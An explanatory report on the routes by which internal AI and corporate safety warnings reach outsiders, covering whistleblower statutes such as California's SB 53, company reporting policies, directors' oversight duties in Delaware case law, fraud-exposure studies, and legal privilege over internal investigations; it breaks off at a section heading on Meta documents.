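# How internal safety warnings reach outsiders: internal review, whistleblowing, regulators and lawsuits, and the law that governs each

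## How safety warnings get out, and the legal terms involved

A safety warning is a statement by someone inside an organisation that its product or conduct is dangerous, whether or not anyone is breaking a law. Usually, an employee notices a possible danger and tells a manager or colleague, and the organisation then acts on the warning, rejects it or loses track of it. People outside the organisation, such as customers, police, regulators and the press, may never hear of it.

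In June 2025, employees at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user who had described gun violence to the chatbot over several days. About a dozen of them discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but judged that the conversations did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported the internal debate, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter described in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). The danger came more from the user than from the model, and nobody can know whether calling the police would have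 changed anything. But the concern had reached people with the power to act on it, and it went no further until after the shooting.

### Four routes to outsiders

A warning can reach outsiders in four ways: the organisation discloses it, an insider discloses it, a regulator obtains it, or a court compels its release.

Most of what outsiders learn about AI developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, who disclose it by choice, by industry custom or under a legal duty, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor. The company decides what to disclose and when, unless a statute sets the content and the deadline.

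A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone who can act on it. Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, described how the firm had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, counts Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who risked liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and notes that his disclosure led to a series of federal inquiries.

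Regulators can inspect companies, demand records or require reports. They sometimes find problems they were not looking for; for example, an agency checking a drug company's products may discover false accounts. For AI, this route was still limited in mid-2025. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that the United States mostly did not require safety evaluations, outside audits or incident reports.

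Courts usually come last, because a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a claim, and in safety cases that tends to be someone the danger has already hurt. But courts can compel extensive disclosure through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In American federal courts, Rule 26, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, allows discovery of "any nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case.

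### What closes the routes

The word "nonprivileged" creates a large exception. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. It covers the communications but not the underlying facts, and a client who used the advice to further a crime or fraud can lose it. Work product is material someone prepared because they expected litigation, and an opponent usually cannot obtain it.

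A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Details of how a company trains a model can qualify. A judge may still order a company to produce trade secrets. Under Rule 26(c), a party, or anyone else who receives a discovery request, can ask for a protective order limiting who may see the documents. Under such an order, the plaintiff's lawyers may be allowed to read a warning that is kept from the public.

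Contracts can stop insiders from taking safety warnings to outsiders. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the other party, even criticism based on public facts. In May 2024, the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad versions of both or lose equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold note that the company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but that other AI companies remained free to propose similar ones.

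The law counters such pressure with the protected disclosure, a report that meets a statute's conditions. Punishing someone for making one is unlawful. The conditions typically concern the subject of the report and who receives it. An employee who tells the truth about a subject the statute does not cover, or tells it to a journalist instead of an agency, may get no protection. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm inflicted on someone because of a report. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, add two forms that matter especially in AI companies. Dismissal can put at risk the shares that make up much of an engineer's pay, and many staff hold visas that depend on the job.

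### Person, document and organisation

A law may protect the person who speaks up, the document that records the warning, or the organisation that the warning concerns. Readers of news reports often confuse these protections, but a law that protects one of these does not necessarily protect the others.

A hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold helps distinguish them. An AI company trains a new model, and a routine internal test reveals that a user who bypasses its safeguards could get it to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, and publicly misdescribes the test results.

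If an evaluator at this company reports the results to a government agency, a whistleblower statute may forbid the company to dismiss the evaluator for doing so. The statute does not require the test report to be published or, by itself, penalise the company for the release.

If a victim sues after an attack, the company's lawyers may withhold a memo in which managers asked them about legal exposure, under attorney-client privilege. They cannot use the privilege to stop the evaluator from testifying about what the test found, because it does not cover facts. Sending a lawyer a copy of the test report does not make the report privileged either, because it is an ordinary engineering record. The privilege belongs to the company, as the client, so it does not protect the evaluator, who may face a claim for disclosing the memo.

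Some legal protections apply to the organisation itself. To encourage companies to report their own failures, a legislature may promise them lower penalties or bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence. Outsiders then learn of the problem, but the company faces lighter legal consequences. Settlement has a similar effect, since a company that settles usually pays without admitting wrongdoing.

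### Why a danger is harder to protect than a crime

It is doubtful that the evaluator in that example would have any protection under the law that Bullock and Arnold describe. Most whistleblower protection depends on whether the company has broken the law, and before a disaster nobody could say with confidence that it had. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits afterwards, since some American criminal statutes are very broad. California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of federal, state or local law, whether internally or to government, according to the legal research group LawAI. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have violated any law.

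New technologies widen the gap because products come out before the rules that govern them. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether its practices were legal, new services with slightly different technology had appeared, and their legality was unsettled until a Supreme Court ruling in 2005. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint about AI in an open letter demanding a "right to warn." They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

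Some statutes do protect warnings about danger as such. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out that this applies only to disclosures by government employees. The article names New York as the one exception among the states, while Ganz and Koch say there are a few. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports of catastrophic risk from AI, but only by what OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls a relatively narrow subset of employees.

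Even where a danger standard applies, it is harder to meet than it looks, because a danger is a prediction and someone has to decide how likely and how near the harm must be. A crime, by contrast, has elements that a lawyer can check against the facts. The leading example is the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, had told a Washington Post reporter in 2003 that underfunding left the force too small to keep the public safe, and lost her job. The court weighed the likelihood, timing and gravity of the harm. It held that the law clearly protected her statement that traffic accidents had risen on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The harm had already happened, and Chambers had named its cause. The court did not protect her remark in the same article that she had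 asked for $8 million more for the following year, because a budget figure alone does not reveal a danger.

An employee deciding whether to speak cannot count on knowing in advance whether the law will protect what they say. The same court had already heard Chambers's case in 2008 and sent it back because the federal board that hears such appeals had applied the wrong standard. When the board applied the right one, its two members disagreed. One thought the parkway statement was protected, while the other thought none of her statements were. The court's 2010 ruling came more than six years after the interview, and the board still had to reconsider the dismissal.

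A warning can meet the standard before any accident happens. The court cited an earlier case in which an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to hand safety management to people without the right training. The employee's detailed account of the risks was enough for the complaint to go forward. An AI evaluator with test results is in a fairly similar position. A researcher who worries about what a model two generations away might do is in a much less similar one, and Bullock and Arnold expect that highly speculative fears would go unprotected even under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress that borrows the federal wording. They think this limit is sensible because a looser rule could let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor. However, the limit could also exclude warnings about the largest feared harms from AI,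 which are often the least specific.

Reporting dangers is the job of safety staff, but Ganz and Koch warn that in some states an employer can argue that a report made as part of ordinary duties is not whistleblowing.

### Who brings wrongdoing to light

No comparable count exists for safety warnings, so people who write about AI whistleblowing borrow from research on fraud. The most careful study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. Dyck, Morse and Zingales began with 2,171 shareholder class actions filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004 and kept only those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then dropped suits that a court had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million and a few other kinds, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since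 nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

For each case the researchers read about 800 news items to find who had started the chain of events. This is stricter than asking whom the press called the whistleblower. They credit the Enron scandal to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal and not to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the media made famous. Where bets against a company's shares had risen abnormally before the news broke, they credited short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. The other 152 came to light from these sources:

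| Who brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |

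Employees expose more frauds than any other group, but only by a narrow margin. Auditors and the securities regulator, which have a formal duty to catch fraud, together expose about a sixth. If anything, the employees' share is too low, because a journalist or analyst credited with exposing a fraud may have had a secret tip from an insider.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports a larger role for insiders. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, while internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all cases. Ganz and Koch cite a similar figure, saying that whistleblower protections expose 40% of fraud, and they apply it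 to AI. If their figure counts tips as ACFE does, they credit the protections with too much, because ACFE includes tips from customers and suppliers, and people may give tips for reasons unrelated to legal protection.

The two datasets also measure different things. Dyck and colleagues study who exposed large frauds to the outside world. The examiners record how organisations found out that someone was cheating them, with a median loss of $104,000. Under the examiners' definition of occupational fraud, the employer is the victim, so it has good reason to welcome news that a manager is stealing from it. Even so, only 54% of these cases went to law enforcement. A company has less reason to welcome news that its product is dangerous, because it is the source of the problem and may have to delay a release to act on the warning.

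Other findings about fraud also apply poorly to safety warnings. Short sellers and analysts together exposed 28% of the large frauds, but they work from accounts and share prices, which can look healthy until a dangerous product hurts someone. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the False Claims Act, which lets a person who reveals fraud against the government keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. The Act offers no such reward for warning about a danger that has not cost the government money.

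Inside knowledge should help expose problems in AI as it did in the fraud study, because often only the people who built a model can identify its risks. In that study, access to inside information raised an actor's chance of being the one to expose a case by 15 percentage points, although the effect faded once the researchers gave larger frauds more weight. AI employees who speak out probably also put their careers at risk, as those in the study did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% reported that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. That percentage rests on fewer than 20 people, all of whom had chosen to speak, so those who kept silent may have expected worse. Congress had tried to protect whistleblowers in 2002 with provisions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate accounting. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence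 that these had any effect, though their sample ended only two years later.

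## Internal reporting lines and the duties of boards

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required companies listed on American stock exchanges to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to complain about accounting. Many companies now run hotlines that take complaints about almost anything. Until 2026 no American law required a similar channel for warnings about AI models, so AI companies wrote their own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) was the fullest published set at the start of that year, and it shows how a report moves through a company and where it can stop.

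### The path of an internal report

An OpenAI employee who believes that a colleague has broken the law or a company rule can tell a manager, human resources, the legal department or the compliance team. The employee can also use the Integrity Line, a tool for exchanging messages with compliance staff anonymously. Many warnings never reach these channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI company staff, interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know of their employer's reporting system or did not understand it. One insider quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies* felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures.

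OpenAI then triages the report. It aims to acknowledge it within two business days, then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns it to a team. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague, but in a small research team, the details that make an anonymous report usable may also reveal who wrote it. At this stage OpenAI may also notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. Someone below the board makes that judgement, so directors may never learn of a warning that managers consider minor.

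The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The findings then go to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". That manager may have a product to launch, and so good reason to want the matter closed, unless the conflict check catches this.

OpenAI promises people who report concerns internally an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and a notice when it has resolved the issue. An employee who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem or shelved it, and so cannot judge whether to go to a regulator. Employees who report internally also risk retaliation. Wells Fargo employees who called the bank's ethics line about fake accounts said the bank fired them for it.

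OpenAI handles warnings about its models differently. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership or to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The company rightly reasons that people can disagree about safety in good faith, but the review offers little to an employee who thinks the right people had all the facts and decided badly. The OpenAI staff who wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge user were roughly in that position, since managers had heard their concerns and disagreed. OpenAI does investigate intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. It therefore treats a broken rule more seriously than a danger, as most whistleblower law does.

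### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large frontier developers to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports by covered employees. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. They need only believe in good faith that their information indicates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules.

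The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses.

| | SB 53 channel | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Breach of law or company policy, or a workplace hazard | Any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology |
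| Company's task | Investigation, with no set standard | Formal investigation | Review of who decided and on what information |
| News for the reporter | Monthly | Within 30 days and on resolution | When the review ends |
| News for directors | At least quarterly | Audit committee, if serious enough | Board safety committee, "as appropriate" |

SB 53 is strongest on feedback to the reporter and reports to the board, and leaves the rest of the process largely to the company. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company might put the reporting channel under its own lawyers or an executive who could be the subject of a report. It also notes that good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. An employee with an honest but thinly supported worry could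 therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them. The Act does not explicitly forbid companies from finding out who sent a report.

A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. The employee's lawsuit is a greater deterrent. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

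### What AI companies have published

OpenAI's written policy is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It covers contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It also sets no minimum number of deaths for a concern to count. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no explicit commitment to monthly updates or to quarterly reports to directors, and no way to appeal. OpenAI may still do these things in practice.

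Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in December 2025 with a narrower whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promises to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, which AIWI calls a first among frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no full whistleblowing policy by January 2026, though xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had one but kept it private.

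Someone independent of the product teams could check whether these channels work, but few companies have promised this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company that follows good practices without writing them down would still score badly.

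### Whether staff trust these channels

The survey evidence on AI company staff is thin. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that every respondent to an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees had little or no confidence that government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, so the sample may have been very small. Koch founded AIWI, and people who answer a whistleblower charity's questions may be unusually distrustful. The question was also about government, not employers. AIWI has published only individual comments on internal channels. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them rather than outright dismissal. AIWI has since opened a larger survey to staff at six companies. It includes trivia that only insiders should know, to screen out impostors, but lets respondents skip any question,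 including the name of their employer.

Lawyers for whistleblowers are cautious about internal reporting because of the risk of retaliation. AIWI cites research by one of them, Stephen Kohn, finding that people who had reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if going to a regulator were equally risky, because most whistleblowers start inside their company. About three quarters of those who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, had done so, according to its 2021 report. The figure therefore does not show that reporting internally is more dangerous. An employer is also more likely to know who complained to a manager than who wrote to an agency.

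### Do more internal reports mean fewer lawsuits?

The best evidence on internal channels comes from other industries. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 American public companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, a hotline provider that Anthropic also uses, and ran from 2004 to 2017, as Welch wrote in Security Magazine. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read what employees had written, but they knew the type of complaint, how much information it contained, how often managers opened it and how the review ended. They tested whether companies with more reports later faced more or fewer fines and lawsuits, controlling for other company characteristics.

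Companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller material lawsuits and government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Stubben and Welch, gives figures from an earlier draft of their paper. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, a typical difference between companies, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower settlement costs in the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

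Stubben and Welch argue that early reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues. Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which rules out the simplest alternative, that reports merely reflect how much is going wrong. But good management could produce both results, since a well-run company may encourage employees to speak up and also give people fewer reasons to sue. This is plausible because the draft also found that, among large companies, those with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers measure, and nobody assigned hotlines to companies at random. The study is therefore decent evidence that a busy hotline is a healthy sign, but much weaker evidence that adding a hotline to a badly run company would prevent lawsuits.

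It also reveals little about dangerous products. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources matters such as harassment, 8% workplace safety and under 1% accounting. A company can usually resolve a harassment complaint without delaying a launch, but a warning about a model may require a delay. Lawsuits also measure the cost to the company, so a fall in lawsuits could mean that fewer people came to harm, or that the company settled problems quietly before outsiders heard of them.

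### When directors must listen

Directors can face personal liability over a warning that reaches the board, or for failing to ensure that warnings reach it. Delaware law governs the boards of most large American companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Shareholders enforce it through derivative suits, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Directors who were merely careless usually pay nothing because company charters waive such damages, but a charter cannot waive damages for bad faith.

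The leading case, *Caremark* (1996), involved a health care company that had paid about $250 million after the government accused it of rewarding doctors for referrals. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but explained that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that plaintiffs can prove such a claim by showing either that directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or that they set one up and then knowingly ignored it, including the serious warnings ("red flags") it produced. In either case, the directors must have known that they were neglecting their duty, a standard few claims meet.

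*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first kind of claim more realistic. Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the issue. The company answered that it complied with food regulations and that managers discussed safety with the board when needed. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this was not enough and let the suit proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

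The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it and that there was no established way for employees' safety complaints to reach directors. It also alleged that after the first crash the board accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The court allowed the claims against the directors to proceed on both grounds, that they had failed to set up a system for monitoring safety and that they had ignored a red flag. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to create an ombudsperson to whom employees could bring concerns.

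Safety warnings inside a company can fail to reach its board. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737, urged the head of the programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Production continued. Investigators later blamed the two 737 MAX crashes mainly on flight-control software, a different danger from the one Pierson had identified, but Boeing's board had no regular way to hear about either.

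These rulings concerned heavily regulated products, and they let lawsuits continue without finding any director liable. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. The court accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors had allowed the company to break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith. Directors of an AI company could use the same defence if no statute addresses the danger. SB 53 probably weakens that defence, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework now violates state law. The quarterly reports also make it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them.

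According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the company's directors have a further obligation to consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The group says California and Delaware secured this commitment when they allowed the restructuring.

### How shareholders get the records

A derivative suit must describe in detail what the board knew to survive a motion to dismiss, but discovery normally begins only after that motion is denied. Shareholders of Delaware corporations can get evidence earlier through Section 220 of the state's corporation law, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. To investigate suspected wrongdoing, they need only "a credible basis" for the suspicion.

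In *Marchand*, the plaintiff used this right to obtain Blue Bell's board minutes, which showed no sign that directors had heard the warnings managers received. Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages, including directors' emails, some of which helped persuade the court that directors knew the board should have been receiving safety information. Companies usually insist on confidentiality, so inspection does not automatically make records public. Their contents come out when a plaintiff puts them in a complaint and a judge describes them in a published opinion.

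Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders are now generally limited to a list of formal documents, such as minutes, annual financial statements and materials that directors received in connection with board actions. They must describe what they want, and why, with "reasonable particularity". A court can order a company to produce other records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

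Shareholders can still show that a board's minutes never mention safety, which was central to *Marchand*. They will find it harder to get emails like Boeing's. An engineer's warning that managers kept from the board is now especially hard to get, because the list consists largely of documents that reached the board. SB 53 may partly offset this, since it requires large AI developers to give employees' reports to directors. A company could argue that these reports fall outside the list unless the board acted on them, and courts have not yet settled the question.

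### Lawyers who must report upward

An SEC rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires some lawyers to take unresolved warnings to the board. It covers lawyers who represent a public company, or one preparing to go public, in matters before the agency. A lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must tell the company's chief legal officer, who must look into it. If the lawyer does not receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board.

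The rule covers breaches of securities law and of fiduciary duty, including a director's "abdication of duty". A lawyer who learned that a board was deliberately ignoring safety reports might have to act, but a dangerous product alone does not trigger the rule. The SEC has rarely enforced it, and private parties cannot sue under it. The rule also allows, but does not require, a lawyer to tell the SEC in order to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. Disclosures about physical danger fall under state professional rules, most of which let lawyers reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

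## Legal privilege over internal investigations

Companies often ask lawyers to investigate a serious safety warning. Lawyers can judge whether anyone broke the law, and their involvement may also let the company keep the findings from regulators, plaintiffs and the public. The employee who gave the warning has no say in whether outsiders read the lawyers' report.

### What the privilege covers

A party claiming attorney-client privilege must prove that it applies, according to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, a 2025 ruling against Meta. The communication must be confidential, made to get legal advice, and involve a lawyer acting as a lawyer, and the client must not have waived the privilege.

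When the client is a company, courts must also decide which employees' conversations with its lawyers are privileged. The Supreme Court addressed this question in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, had learned that a foreign subsidiary was paying officials to win government business. Its general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad, and lawyers interviewed them and other employees. After Upjohn reported some of the payments to the SEC, the IRS demanded the questionnaires and the lawyers' notes.

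An appeals court had limited the privilege to the "control group", the senior people who decide how a company acts on legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit, reasoning that lower-ranking employees can put the company in legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. A company's lawyers can therefore interview every engineer who worked on a dangerous product and withhold the record of what the engineers told them.

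The Court pointed out that the tax authorities could still question Upjohn's employees about the facts. The authorities had already interviewed about 25 of them from a list the company supplied. Interviewing employees is slower and more expensive than reading the lawyers' notes. It also works only if outsiders know whom to ask, and they often don't when a safety warning never left the company.

Lawyers now usually begin these interviews with an "Upjohn warning". They tell the employee that they represent the company and that only the company can waive the privilege. The warning covers only the conversation with the lawyer, though a nervous employee might take it as an order never to mention the danger to anyone.

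### Advice that is both legal and commercial

Companies rarely investigate safety problems for purely legal reasons, because they also want to repair their products and reassure their customers. The leading case on mixed purposes involved Kellogg Brown and Root (KBR), a military contractor. Harry Barko, a former employee, accused KBR of defrauding the government over contracts in wartime Iraq and asked for the records of its internal investigations. The trial judge asked whether the communications would have existed "but for" the need for legal advice, concluded that KBR had investigated because regulations and its own policy required it, and ordered the company to hand over the records.

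The D.C. Circuit (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, overturned that order in *In re Kellogg Brown and Root*. It held that the privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. The court reasoned that a stricter test would deny the privilege to companies that investigate misconduct because the law requires it. It also extended the privilege to interviews by non-lawyers under the legal department's direction. Under this standard, an AI company could probably withhold lawyers' interviews about a breach of the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

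Federal courts in California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, apply a stricter test based on the primary purpose of a communication. In 2021 their appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, left open whether KBR's looser version should ever apply. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's ruling but dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding it.

The stricter test can leave many communications with lawyers unprotected. In August 2026 Meta tried to stop Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, from testifying that its in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a blanket ban, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which the privilege does not cover. But she planned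 to rule on each communication separately, and protected one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar distinction in a copyright lawsuit over Meta's AI models. Its September 2025 *Discovery Order* treated lawyers' entries in a disputed document as privileged, but not those of an employee who was applying a compliance policy.

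### Sharing a report with a regulator

A company under investigation may want to show a regulator its lawyers' report in the hope of lenient treatment. If it does so voluntarily, it usually loses the privilege against everyone else too. Qwest, a telecommunications company, gave the SEC and the Justice Department about 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements. Shareholders suing Qwest then asked for the same pages, and in 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that they could have them.

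Nearly every federal appeals court that has considered the question has held that a company that shares privileged documents with the government can no longer withhold them from private plaintiffs. The exception is the Eighth Circuit, which in 1978 allowed a company to share documents with the SEC and still withhold them from private plaintiffs. Sharing information orally may also waive protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled that a law firm had waived work product protection for its interview notes by summarising them aloud to SEC staff.

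The rule lets injured people obtain reports that a regulator has already seen, but it also discourages companies from showing reports to regulators. A company can avoid most of this problem by giving the regulator test results and other facts while withholding its lawyers' analysis. Legislatures can also change the rule. Congress did so for banks that share documents with their supervisors, and Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, let AI companies give privileged material to the attorney general without waiving the privilege.

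### Which of four documents could an opponent obtain?

Suppose an AI company tests a new model and finds that it gives usable instructions for disabling a power grid. An engineer emails managers that the model is not safe to release. The head of safety asks the company's lawyer in writing whether a release would break SB 53, and the lawyer hires a security consultancy to investigate. The company releases the model anyway, someone uses it to attack a grid, and the victims sue.

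| Document | Could the victims obtain it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Yes | Engineers produced it to develop the model, not to get legal advice |
| Engineer's email to managers | Yes | It gives a technical opinion and asks for no legal advice |
| Memo to the lawyer | Probably not | It is a confidential request for legal advice |
| Consultant's report | It depends | The answer turns on why the company commissioned it and who has read it |

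The first two documents would probably be the most damaging, since they show what the company knew before the release. The email would be privileged if the engineer had instead sent it privately to the lawyer to ask for legal advice.

The lawyer might answer the memo by telling staff to tone down the test report. Gonzalez Rogers described a similar situation, in which a researcher writes report "A" and the company publishes a revised "A1" on a lawyer's instructions. The Daily Journal reported that the instructions could stay privileged, but the researcher could still testify about what "A" contained. A jury could then compare the two versions without hearing why the company changed the first.

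A consultant's report is privileged if the consultant was helping a lawyer understand technical facts so that the lawyer could give legal advice. It may also be work product if the company commissioned it because it expected a lawsuit. Courts have tested these claims most often after data breaches. Capital One, an American bank, had to disclose a consultant's report on its 2019 breach because it would have wanted a similar report even without litigation. It already had the consultant under contract for such work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its auditor.

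After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran two investigations with separate teams. One team worked for ordinary business purposes to establish what had happened, while the other advised the lawyers. A judge let Target withhold most of the second team's work. An AI company that did the same would have to disclose an ordinary technical account but could keep its most candid analysis confidential.

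Trying to secure the privilege can make an investigation worse. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators about data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, because a court might order the company to disclose them. If AI companies' lawyers did the same, the engineers fixing a model might never learn everything the investigators found.

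### Four Meta documents and the crime-fraud exception

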